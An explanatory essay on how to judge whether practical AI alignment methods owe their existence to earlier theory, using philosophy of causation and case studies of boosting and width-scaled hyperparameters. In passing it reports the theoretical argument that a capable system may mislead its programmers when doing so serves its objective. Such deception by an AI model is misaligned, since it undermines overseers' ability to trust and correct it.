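# Judging whether a practical alignment method owes its existence to prior theory

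## The question and the dispute behind it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of the work is practical. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, change the training and test again. The field also has a theoretical tradition, older than today's language models, whose members prove theorems about idealised reasoners, build mathematical models of agents, or argue from general premises about what a very capable system would do. The best-known institution in this tradition is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. The most mathematical part of the tradition is called agent foundations.

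Researchers disagree about how much practical alignment methods owe to earlier theory. Some think theorists identified the problems engineers now work on, and often came up with the ideas they use. Others think engineers would have developed the same methods anyway, and that theorists have mostly named and justified them.

The disagreement is easiest to see in a short exchange from July 2023. David Manheim's brief essay *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (2023) argues for continuing mathematical research at a time when language models had drawn most people's attention elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and once the leading advocate of such research, had said that too little time remained for it to matter. Manheim thought this premature, and his first reason was partly historical. He wrote, without giving examples, that many machine-learning safety agendas "are investigating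 issues identified years earlier by foundational research" and draw on that research at least in part.

A reader asked for examples, and Manheim offered two. The first was that large parts of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, exist because people worry that future systems will deceive them. The second was that theorists had foreseen goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere. They had treated it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

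A critic objected that interpretability is machine-learning work, and that it was unclear whether the link between Goodhart's law and goal misgeneralization had anything to do with mathematics. Manheim agreed about interpretability, which he saw as benefiting from theory rather than being theory itself. He added that Goodhart-type problems had inspired quantilizers, a formal design for an agent that picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one. The critic answered that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was conceptual, and asked how it could show that mathematics is useful. Manheim replied that this took "mathematical" too narrowly. He said that almost everything in agent foundations was what people had called mathematical AI research five to seven years before, and that he was fine with calling it foundational conceptual research instead.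 Another reader remarked that a few good examples would make Manheim's case completely, and that without them it was very easy to stay sceptical.

The critic was right on the narrow point that an essay defending mathematics needs examples with mathematics in them. But the two also meant different things by "theory". Manheim counts a plain-English argument about deception, while his critic expected equations. They also disagree about what counts as influence. For Manheim, it is enough that theorists raised a worry and later researchers work on it, whereas his critic wants to see the link. Quantilizers are an odd example here because, although they are certainly mathematical, Manheim showed one piece of theory inspiring another. His first two examples, interpretability and goal misgeneralization, are a field of study and a failure, not methods for making a model behave better.

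### Methods and theories

A practical alignment method is a procedure that someone can run on a real AI system to make it behave more as people intend. Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers qualifies. So does altering a network's internal state while it runs, if that makes its answers more honest. A proof about an agent with unlimited computing power does not qualify, nor does the discovery that a model cheats on its tests, even if it is useful.

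Prior theory means any theorem, formal model, conceptual framework or informal argument that predates the method. These four kinds of theory can help an engineer in very different ways.

A theorem is proved from stated assumptions. Those assumptions need not be true of anything in the world, a point Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) makes in contrasting mathematics with science. One example from the alignment literature is the work on Löbian cooperation, in which programs can read each other's code and each cooperates once it can prove that the other will.

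A formal model describes an idealised system precisely enough to reason about it mathematically. AIXI, the model that comes up most often in these debates, is a perfect learner. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simple ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

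Conceptual frameworks are looser and supply a vocabulary and a way of dividing up a subject. MIRI's work on "embedded agency", for instance, starts from the observation that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and sorts the resulting puzzles under headings such as decision theory and robust delegation.

The last kind is informal argument, made in ordinary language. In 2017, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that if a system models what its programmers believe, and expects to do better at its objective when they believe something false, then it has a reason to mislead them. His argument uses no mathematics, and much of the later worry about deception rests on similar reasoning.

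Some theories have more than one version. Goodhart's law began as an informal remark in economics, and formal versions came only later, so anyone who says that it influenced a method should specify which version.

### Where a theory can enter

A method develops in stages. Someone chooses a problem, thinks of a way to deal with it, turns that idea into a design, and gives reasons to believe the design works. Other people may then adopt it.

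Suppose a company finds that its chatbot flatters users. Its engineers might have looked for flattery because a theorist had argued that a system trained on approval will seek approval (choice of problem). They might have taken the idea of penalising answers that change with the user's stated opinions from a formal model (idea), or used an equation to set the size of the penalty (design). A theorem might show that the penalty reduces flattery under certain assumptions (justification). A rival company might then copy the method because it found the theorem impressive (adoption). A theory that contributed at any one of these points has influenced the method, even if it played no part in the other four.

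In all of Manheim's examples, theory influenced the choice of problem. Defenders of theory often expect little or no more than that. The essay *How theory can help AI safety*, by researchers in agent foundations, grants that the gold standard for a theory is direct calculation, as when Newton worked out trajectories and tides, but says that agent foundations will probably not be useful at that level. In its other historical examples, theory helped less directly. Physicists learned from E = mc² that matter could in principle yield enormous energy, which gave them a reason to keep studying radioactivity long before anyone understood the nucleus. Chaos theory gave forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. Programmers prefer an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input size to one whose running time grows with the cube, and they seldom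 calculate how long either will take. The researchers mostly hope for qualitative results like this last one.

If theory helps in that way, inspecting a method's design could miss the theory's influence entirely. But such influence is also easy to claim, because theorists have worried about so many problems that almost any alignment method will address one of them.

The opposite also happens, and a theory accompanies a project without influencing its design. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, makes this accusation about scalable oversight, a family of proposals from around 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Ngo writes that any theoretical merits the proposals had were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their inventors went on to do. He thinks a far-sighted person interested only in more capable models would have done very little of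 that engineering differently. Ngo worked at OpenAI, where much of this happened, though he joined only in 2021. His accusation is that the theory didn't influence the design, and it could be correct even if the theory was the only reason the inventors took up the problem.

### Some terms from machine learning

The disputed methods all act on neural networks, and five terms are enough to follow them.

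A base model is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, but has not yet been trained further to behave in a particular way. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since either can follow a question in written text.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are pieces of text. Researchers write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the answer y given the prompt x.

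A reward, often written r(x, y), is a number that scores an action or a whole answer. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase the average reward. Goodhart's law is relevant because the score may not capture what anyone wants.

A reward model is a second network that scores answers when no formula can. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and the network learns to predict their judgements. It can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

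Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. Someone can therefore influence a model either by retraining its weights or by altering its activations as it runs.

### What depends on the answer

One reason the question matters is funding. In 2017 Daniel Dewey led the technical AI safety work of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and had to assess MIRI. MIRI argued that foundational research "will make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future", in the words of its technical agenda. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey looked for a past case in which someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design it so that the problem never arose.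 He found none. He thought the lack of such a case for AIXI was especially telling, because AIXI was so close to MIRI's work. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he discounted this as a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

Dewey thought mature work of this kind had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place. He put the chance at about 10% given the alternatives, especially training systems to reason from human examples and feedback. At those odds, he still wanted some of the work to continue because hardly anyone else would fund it, but he was not keen on expanding MIRI.

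Soares replied that AIXI was the wrong precedent because it combined insights the field was already using, so the synthesis added little. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful basic theory, and noted that Bayesian justifications help in modern machine learning. The two men counted different kinds of contribution, so they could have agreed on every historical fact and still reached different estimates. Dewey asked for theory used in the design or repair of a system and discounted inspiration. Soares's examples included cases in which theory helps people see why a technique is sound and which tools to use.

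Funders also have to choose among kinds of theory. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists mathematical models of training among the research areas of its Alignment Project, and asks whether such a model could predict how sensitive a network's weights are to its training data. This theory is about the networks people actually train, so we could infer little about it from a poor record for AIXI.

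Individual researchers face the same choice about how to spend their own time. Manheim supports theory partly for reasons other than its record. He argues that progress might be slower than people expect, which would give theory time to produce results, and that methods that work on present systems might fail on much more capable ones. In a comment on his essay, Geoffrey Miller added that mathematical work costs very little compared with work that needs skilled programmers and large computers. So a person could deny theory any credit for past methods and still recommend it. Ngo comes close to this position, since he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks.

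Sceptics answer that the historical record makes theory look more successful than it is. In a comment under Altair's post, an anonymous critic argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and never hear about the far larger amount that did not. A commenter called aysja cited Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory in reply, arguing that most experiments also produce nothing useful and that the value of the successes is what matters. The critic responded that aysja had conflated philosophy with mathematics, and that those theories succeeded only once scientists had checked them against experiment. Commenters had the same dispute under Manheim's essay two years earlier, but with weaker examples.

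Newer evidence bears on whether inventing a method takes theoretical guidance at all. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) describes giving ten alignment failures to automated researchers, which are AI systems that devise and test methods on their own. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the systems human ideas to start from did not improve the results. These results do not show that theory is dispensable, because Anthropic describes the failures as well-characterized, so somebody had already chosen and described the problems, and the automated researchers had presumably absorbed a good deal of alignment theory from their training text.

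Another question is how far to trust a method. Some theorists hope to prove that a system will behave as intended, even in situations that nobody tested. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, explain why this requires a great deal from a theory. They call a theory precise if one can build at least two further levels of reasoning on top of it, as engineers do with physics, and imprecise if it is closer to a locally useful analogy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher they cite, expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. Dewey worried that any usable approximation of an ideal design might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

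If a theorem's assumptions hold for a system, its conclusion holds too, whether someone proved it before the method existed or ten years after. But nobody can check all the assumptions against a large neural network, so whether the theory or the method came first is useful evidence about them. When a theorist recommends an untried design and it then works, the assumptions have passed a test they could have failed. A theorist who starts from a method that already works can keep adjusting the assumptions until the proof goes through, so the method's success doesn't test them in the same way.

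## Two senses in which a method can owe its existence to a theory

A theory can be the actual source of a method even if engineers would have found that method without it. Philosophers of causation have argued about cases like this for decades. Their best-known example involves thrown rocks, but it applies to research with little change.

### What would have happened otherwise

A natural way to test whether one event caused another is to ask what would have happened without the first. David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built an analysis on this question. If an event E would not have occurred without an earlier event C, then E depends on C, and C is a cause of E. Lewis took the idea from David Hume and added an account of when a statement about an unrealised possibility is true. On this account, E depends on C if some possible world in which neither occurs is closer to the actual world than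 any in which E occurs without C.

When Lewis imagines the world without C, he normally keeps history the same until just before C. Suppose a theorist and an engineer both read a news story about a chatbot that flatters its users. The theorist publishes a mathematical model of flattery, and a month later the engineer, who has not seen it, releases a fix. In the closest alternative world without the model, the news story still appears and the engineer still releases the fix at the same time. The method therefore does not depend on the theory, even though the theory came first and the same story prompted both. Lewis rejects the argument that without the model there would have been no news story, and therefore no fix.

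Lewis's analysis has trouble with cases that involve a backup cause. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) describes two expert rock-throwers, Suzy and Billy, who both aim at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had never thrown. The shattering therefore does not depend on her throw, yet she plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one process brings about a result and stops another that would have done the same. It is a form of overdetermination, in which more than one factor would have been enough to bring about the result. If both rocks had struck together, the overdetermination would have been symmetrical. Lewis declined to test his analysis on symmetrical cases because he had no firm opinion about them.

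Now suppose a laboratory in Leeds starts from a mathematical model of flattery and derives a training penalty for answers that change with the user's stated opinions. A laboratory in Lyon, which knows nothing of the model, is developing the same penalty by trial and error. Leeds publishes in March, when Lyon is two months from finishing, and Lyon drops its project. The Leeds team relied on the model at every step, but Lyon would have finished the penalty by May without it.

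Lewis tried to deal with preemption by defining causation as a chain of dependences. Whether this works here depends on when Lyon gives up. If Leeds announces its project in January and Lyon stops at once, the penalty depends from January onwards on Leeds carrying on. Leeds's project depended on the model, so a chain runs from the model to the penalty, and the model counts as a cause under Lewis's definition. But if Lyon keeps working until the day the Leeds paper appears, the Leeds work is never necessary, so there is no chain. Suzy's throw has the same problem, because Billy's rock is on its way until the bottle breaks.

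Hall answers the objection that Suzy at least affected when and how the bottle broke. In a variation he credits to Steve Yablo, Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors and an engine, which he has programmed to make sure that the bottle breaks at exactly the moment and in exactly the way that it does. Suzy's throw now makes no difference even to the details, but she still broke the bottle. By the time of *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis himself thought it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails.

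### Production and dependence

Hall concludes that people use the word "cause" for two relations, dependence and production. Lewis began with dependence. In production, one event helps to bring about another through a connected series of steps, as when Suzy's throw breaks the bottle. Hall compares "mother", which can mean the woman who supplied the egg, the woman who gave birth or the woman who raised the child. People seldom notice that ambiguity because one woman usually did all three, and production and dependence usually coincide too.

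Production means that a theory was part of the actual chain of thought and work that led to a method. Dependence means that without the theory, the method would have appeared later, in another form, or not at all. A theory and a method can have both relations, either one alone, or neither.

If Lyon were not part of the story, and nobody else would have thought of the penalty for twenty years, the penalty would both have come from the model and have depended on it. Most sceptics would give theory the credit in such a case, but they doubt that there are many.

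When we include Lyon again, the model still produced the penalty, but the penalty hardly depended on it. A historian who asks how the penalty came about should still begin with the model, even though funding the model only made the penalty arrive two months earlier.

Dependence without production is harder to see. In Hall's example, set in a future war, Suzy is flying a bomber towards its target while Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot hundreds of miles away. Had Billy missed, the enemy would have destroyed Suzy's plane, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. But no series of events leads from his shot to her bombs. He only prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. Hall finds the same structure in an older example, in which heavy April rain saves a forest from burning in May and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, no forest would have been left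 to burn in June, but nobody would say that the rain started the fire.

Theories can do this in at least two ways. One is by removing an obstacle. Suppose Lyon's managers are about to cancel the trial-and-error project because they believe a penalty will only teach the chatbot to flatter more subtly. A theorist proves that this cannot happen under conditions the managers accept, and they let the work continue. Another is by ruling out a rival idea. Suppose Lyon prefers training the chatbot on a list of approved opinions, until a theorist shows that no such list can cover new topics. Lyon then abandons the list and moves its programmers to the penalty. In either case, the engineers might finish the penalty without reading any of the mathematics, and someone who searched its design for traces of theory would find none. Chaos theory could have influenced meteorology in this way, if researchers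 who gave up on month-ahead forecasts put their time into better short-range ones.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since one could count the managers' decision as part of the work that led to the penalty. The useful distinction is between a theory that people used to work out the method and one that merely allowed them to do that work. A theory that prompts an engineer to look for flattery in the first place helps produce the method, because her work begins with it.

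A theory can also describe a method correctly without having either relation to it. Suppose a theorem about flattery appears in a journal that nobody at Leeds or Lyon reads, and a survey later presents the penalty as an application of the theorem. The survey might be right about the mathematics, but the theorem neither led anyone to the penalty nor removed any obstacle to it.

Hall admits that some cases don't fit this scheme. In one, Suzy's bomber has a second escort, who would have shot down the enemy if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy, and he still did not produce it, yet most people would want to give him some credit. If an impenetrable shield protects the bomber instead of the second escort, that inclination more or less disappears. Likewise, the theorist who persuaded Lyon's managers might have had a colleague ready to make the same case the next morning. It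 would be odd to say that the theorist had contributed nothing, though less odd if the managers had never had the power to cancel the project.

### Long chains of influence

Defenders of theory often trace credit through several steps. For example, an essay persuades a student to work on safety, the student joins a company, and years later the company releases a method. Hall thinks production is transitive, so on his account the essay helped produce the method if each step produced the next.

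One event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. In one of Hall's examples, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, trips, and arrives too late. The breakage depends on his trip, and the trip depends on his setting out, but the breakage doesn't depend on his setting out, because the window would also have broken if he had stayed where he was.

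Something similar can happen in research. A theorist publishes an argument that flattery penalties are dangerous, and a company's board considers banning them. In response, an engineer runs an experiment that changes the board's mind. The company's penalty depends on the experiment, and the experiment depends on the theorist's argument. But without the argument, the board would not have considered a ban, and the company would have released its penalty anyway. So showing that each step depended on the one before does not show that the method depended on the theory. That requires checking directly whether the method would have existed without the theory.

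### Which relation matters

Hall argues that dependence is what matters for decisions. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench but probably lose if you play. You should obviously stay on the bench, even though you can help to produce a victory only by playing.

A funder is in the same position, so Daniel Dewey roughly halved his estimate of the chance that MIRI's research would help once he allowed for other routes to the same end. Richard Ngo was also making a claim about dependence when he remarked that someone without the theorists' motives would have done nearly the same engineering on scalable oversight.

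Production matters more for telling the history accurately and for giving people credit. How much to trust a theory is a separate question. If the Leeds model correctly predicted that an untried penalty would work, that success is equally good evidence for the model even though Lyon was two months behind.

### From yes or no to how much

Dependence comes in degrees. Hall quotes Lewis's remark that "It is one thing to postpone an event, another to cancel it." A theory that brings a method forward by two months makes much less difference than one that brings it forward by twenty years, although the method would have appeared eventually in both cases. So it is better to ask how much later the method would have appeared without the theory, in what form, and with what probability.

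These questions interact. Suppose that, without the Leeds model, the penalty had a 60% chance of appearing two months later, a 30% chance of appearing two years later, and a 10% chance of appearing ten years later. The sceptic is right that it would most likely have arrived within two months. But the average delay is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 24 + 0.1 × 120, or about 20 months, and more than half of that comes from the unlikely ten-year wait. A funder who considers only the most likely alternative will undervalue the model.

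Whether a method owes its form to a theory depends on how broadly one describes the method. Lewis gives the example of Socrates, who died by drinking hemlock. Had Socrates fled and met a hungry lion, that particular death would not have occurred, but he would still have died. Similarly, a penalty with the exact formula used at Leeds might depend heavily on the Leeds model, while "some training method that reduces flattery" hardly depends on it at all. A more detailed description can make the method look more dependent on theory, so defenders and sceptics of theory could each choose the description that favours their side. They should agree on one before they argue.

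Lewis's later theory suggests another way to look at form. As Hall summarises it, one event influences another if changing how the first occurred would change how the second occurred. If the engineers would have changed the penalty to match a different equation in the Leeds model, then the model shaped the penalty. If they would have built the same penalty whatever the equation, the model had little influence on the design.

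### Counting how close a factor came to being decisive

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a numerical measure for cases with several causes. A factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. A factor that is not a cause at all gets 0.

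Suppose Leeds adopted its penalty for three reasons, each sufficient alone: the mathematical model, customer complaints and an engineer's hunch. The adoption depends on the model only if the complaints and the hunch are both removed, so k = 2 and the model's degree of responsibility is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the complaints and the hunch each get 1/3.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the six remaining supporters could then have reversed it by switching too. So k = 5 for every voter, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

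*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2ᵏ might sometimes fit people's intuitions better, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32. The measure also ignores how many others were equally decisive. A lone voter who decides an election 1–0 gets a degree of 1, and so does each member of the majority in a 100–99 vote.

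The number also depends on how one models the situation. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw 1/2 if Billy's throw must be removed to make hers decisive. But a more detailed model also records whose rock hit the bottle, so one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's did not. Suzy's throw is then decisive without any changes, and it gets 1. Chockler and Halpern think this may be cheating, because it requires imagining that Billy throws and misses when he never misses. The same objection could be made to giving the Leeds model full responsibility by holding fixed the fact that Lyon never published.

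### Why the shares need not add up to one

In the example with three reasons, the degrees of responsibility happen to add up to one, but in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election to 6.

Measuring credit by what would be lost without a contribution gives the same kind of result. Suppose theory and engineering together give an 80% chance of finding a method within ten years, engineering alone gives 30%, theory alone gives 10%, and neither gives 0%. Removing the theory lowers the chance by 50 percentage points, and removing the engineering lowers it by 70. The credit then adds up to 120 points, although the chance was only 80%. The extra 40 points come from what theory and engineering achieve only in combination, which is included in full in both losses.

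The opposite happens when theory and engineering can back each other up. If either alone would give a 70% chance, and both together give 80%, then losing one lowers the chance by only 10 points. The two separate losses add up to 20 points, although losing both would remove all 80.

So a theorist and an engineer can both be right that the method would not exist without their work. A large contribution from the engineer does not imply that the theorist's was small.

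The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives shares that do add up. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when the contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose a method needs a theory and either of two engineering tricks, and all three are available. The theory completes the recipe in four of the six possible orders and each trick in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) favours this approach because it covers every combination in which a contributor matters, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the smallest. Shapley shares are suitable for dividing a prize but are a poor guide to whether to cut a budget, because the theory's share here is only 2/3 even though there would be no method without it.

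### Whether such claims can be tested

A sceptic might object that nobody can rerun the history of machine learning without a given theory, so everyone will imagine whichever alternative suits them. The objection has some merit, since Lewis concedes that judgements of similarity between worlds are vague and that causation is therefore vague too.

But people routinely use indirect evidence to test claims about what would have happened. Nobody can observe whether a particular smoker with lung cancer would have avoided it without cigarettes. Yet Halpern points out that researchers once doubted whether smoking caused cancer, and the causal account has since prevailed. In his framework, people who disagree about causes are disagreeing about which model of the world fits the evidence better, and anyone still unsure can assign a probability to each model. Similarly, if a method would have appeared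 anyway, other people with similar tools and motives should have been getting close to it.

Chockler and Halpern give an example of applying such general evidence to a single case. Spraying insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Joe sprays his field and his neighbour Glenn catches a cold. Of every 30 people who catch colds near a sprayed field, 20 would have caught one anyway and 10 would not. If nothing else is known about Glenn, the probability that his cold depended on the spraying is 1/3.

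We can reason the same way about research teams. Suppose 20% of teams without a certain theory find a method within five years, compared with 30% of otherwise similar teams that have it. If the theory never causes a team to fail, the chance that a successful team with the theory would have failed without it is again 1/3. The chance is higher if the theory sometimes misleads teams. For example, if it causes five teams in every hundred to fail when they would otherwise have succeeded, only 15 of the 30 successes would have happened without it, and the chance rises to 1/2. Nobody has figures like these for alignment methods. Rates of independent reinvention are the nearest substitute.

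Preemption tends to remove evidence of the alternative. When Lyon drops its project, it publishes nothing, so a historian who counts papers will conclude that only Leeds was working on the method. Lyon's engineers might later say they were two months from finishing, but without dated drafts or code, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether it was two months or two years.

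## Theories that produce a method, explain it or only name it

Without dated drafts, a historian usually has only the method and the paper that introduced it. The paper gives reasons to believe the method works, and readers easily mistake those reasons for an account of how the inventors found it.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach coined the standard terms for this difference in 1938. As Aufrecht explains in *Values in Science* (2010), Reichenbach distinguished the "context of discovery", the way a scientific theory actually developed, from the "context of justification", its rational reconstruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, his version was more complex than the common one, in which discovery means conceiving an idea and justification means checking it. Paul Hoyningen-Huene thinks the useful core of the distinction is the difference between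 a descriptive and a normative perspective, roughly what people did and whether they were right. Aufrecht's *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (2018) extends Hoyningen-Huene's work.

Disputes about credit are mostly about discovery, but in engineering, discovery and justification overlap. If an engineer builds an untried design because she has theoretical grounds to expect it to work, her justification is part of the discovery. Discovery also has to cover the whole development of a method, not just a moment of insight.

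Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described how a theory can guide this longer process. A research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up. It also has a negative heuristic, or rules about what not to try, and a positive heuristic, which suggests what to try next. Newton first modelled a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. His third law ruled out a fixed sun, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. Anyone who knew the laws could have predicted this change, and Lakatos stresses that no observation prompted it.

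Lakatos also discusses the chemist William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers and blamed the exceptions on impure samples. Prout's followers set out to purify the elements and overturned one accepted theory of purification after another. Lakatos thought this work would have been worthwhile even if Prout's idea had had no foundation. But Lakatos was writing what he called rationally reconstructed history, so his examples are better evidence that a theory could have guided people this way than that it did.

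### Four roles, and how to test for them

A generating theory is one from which the inventors derived the method or one of its design choices. Newton's laws had this role in his revised model of the planets. The main evidence that a theory generated a method is a theory-specific feature, a design choice that the theory calls for and ordinary engineering motives would not suggest.

People learned from a problem-setting theory which failure to look for or prevent, but not how to do it. Prout's theory played this role for chemists. The test is whether anyone had run into the failure before the theory appeared. If customers were already complaining about a flattering chatbot, a theorist who then warned of flattery did not set the problem. The theorist probably did set it if nobody had seen a chatbot flatter users and engineers started checking for it after reading the warning.

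A justifying theory explains why a method works or should be trusted, no matter when someone first applied the theory to the method. One can test for this by deriving a prediction from the theory that could turn out false, such as a condition under which the method will stop working, and checking whether it holds.

A naming theory only gives people a word for a failure or procedure they already knew about. We can test for this by replacing the word with a plain description. If every prediction and design choice stays the same, and people would have worked on the same things without the word, the theory only supplied a name.

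A theory can have more than one of these roles, and it can justify one method while generating another.

### Looking for theory-specific features

Suppose the Leeds laboratory's mathematical model of flattery implies that the penalty should be divided by the square of the number of turns in a conversation. An engineer tuning the penalty by hand would probably use a constant, so if the released code includes this division, the model is a likely source of it.

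The probability that Leeds worked from the model depends on how often the square would appear in designs made without the model. A historian might start with a 20% probability that Leeds worked from it, and estimate that a design based on the model would contain the square 90% of the time. If only 5% of other designs would contain the square, finding it raises the probability to about 82%. If half of them would, the probability rises only to about 31%.

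The test can mislead in both directions. Engineers may copy a feature from someone else's code without knowing the theory behind it, or find it by trying many settings. Inventors who started from a theory may simplify their design until nothing distinctive is left. The test also needs a theory definite enough to rule out some designs, because otherwise any design will seem to follow from it.

This distinction is most useful for methods such as debate between AI systems and training for shutdownability, whose designers began with formal arguments. Four machine-learning methods from outside AI safety are better for trying it out, because who gets the credit for them matters less.

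### Boosting

Boosting, which combines many poor classifiers into one good one, began as a question about two definitions in the mathematical theory of learning that Leslie Valiant founded. A strong learner is an algorithm that, given enough examples, can almost always get its error as low as anyone asks. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether every problem with a weak learner must also have a strong one.

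Robert Schapire proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) that it must, and his proof contained a procedure. Train one classifier on ordinary examples. Train a second on a selection of examples chosen so that the first is right exactly half the time. Train a third only on examples where the first two disagree, and let all three vote. If each classifier has an error of at most ε on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most

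3ε² − 2ε³.

An error of 40% therefore falls to 35.2%. Using three such committees as the voters in a larger committee lowers it to about 28%, and repeating the step lowers it further.

Engineers took up a later version, AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Schapire developed in the mid-1990s. AdaBoost gives each training example a weight. When a classifier has a weighted error of ε, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the examples that classifier got right by ε/(1 − ε). If the error is 20%, this factor is 1/4, so the correctly classified examples go from 80% of the original total weight to 20%, the same as the misclassified ones. On the reweighted data, the latest classifier does no better than chance, so the next one has to learn something new. Freund and Schapire proved an upper limit on the final vote's training error. If every classifier has a weighted error of 40%, the vote gets at most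 about 13% of the training examples wrong after 100 rounds, and about 0.2% after 300.

An engineer might think of giving difficult examples more weight, as a teacher would, but she would have no particular reason to choose the method's exact weighting factor, which follows from the mathematics. The problem also came from theory, since a practitioner is unlikely to have worried about whether two definitions of learning coincide. The case that theory produced the method is therefore very strong. It is much harder to estimate how long engineers would have taken to find something similar without the theory.

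AdaBoost also acquired a justifying theory that had no part in its invention. In 2000 Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that AdaBoost amounts to building a statistical model one piece at a time, using a particular measure of error. This became a generating theory when Friedman used it to develop gradient boosting, which works with many other measures of error.

### Scaling hyperparameters with width

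Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training a network, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Searching for good settings on a very large model takes too much compute, so engineers guess them from smaller models, often badly. In one small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width, the number of units in each layer, grew from 256 to 8,192.

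Greg Yang had written a series of theoretical papers about what happens to neural networks as their width goes to infinity. In 2020 he and Edward Hu derived scaling rules, the Maximal Update Parametrization or µP, under which every layer keeps learning in that limit. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues reasoned that if a network behaves sensibly in the limit, its best settings should also stabilise as it gets wider, so an engineer could find them on a narrow network and copy them to a wide one.

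They explain the idea with a sum of n independent random numbers that average zero. The sum typically grows like √n. Dividing it by √n gives a quantity that behaves almost the same way for any large n, so a multiplier that works best for one such n will also be nearly best for a larger one. As n grows, the sum shrinks toward zero if it is divided by n, and grows without limit if it isn't divided at all.

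Some of the resulting design choices seem strange unless one knows the theory. The clearest example is in attention, which transformers, the networks behind most language models, use to decide which parts of a text are relevant to each other. Attention multiplies two lists of d numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. Engineers normally divide this sum by √d, which is correct at the start of training, when the two lists are unrelated. But training makes them related, so the products stop cancelling and the sum grows in proportion to d. µP therefore divides by d. An engineer who looked only at an untrained network would have no reason to make this change.

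µP also changes the other layers. In a simple network of width n, the output weights start with a variance of 1/n² instead of the usual 1/n. Under ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate for the input layer is multiplied by n, and the one for the output layer is divided by n. Yang and Hu's earlier paper had covered only this kind of training, so the team derived new rules for Adam, the optimiser that engineers commonly use for language models.

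In a translation experiment, settings copied from a model a quarter as wide gave good results under µP but made training diverge under the standard rules. The team also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning used 7% as much computation as training the larger model. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, but the comparison with the team's own retrained baseline was flawed because the baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention and ran at lower numerical precision.

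Yang and colleagues call this the first major practical benefit of the earlier theory, and the method's design supports that claim. Still, engineers already had some of the pieces. Fairseq, a toolkit for training language models, treated the input layer in an equivalent way by default. A popular way of setting initial weights also scales like µP in a very simple network, but not in one with normalization layers. Another team had found a rule relating learning rate to width by experiment, but it broke down in networks with normalization. Finding just one of µP's choices in somebody's code is therefore weak evidence that the theory produced it. Finding the full set is better evidence, because the settings have to scale together for the method to work, and an engineer who changed them one at a time might see little reason to continue.

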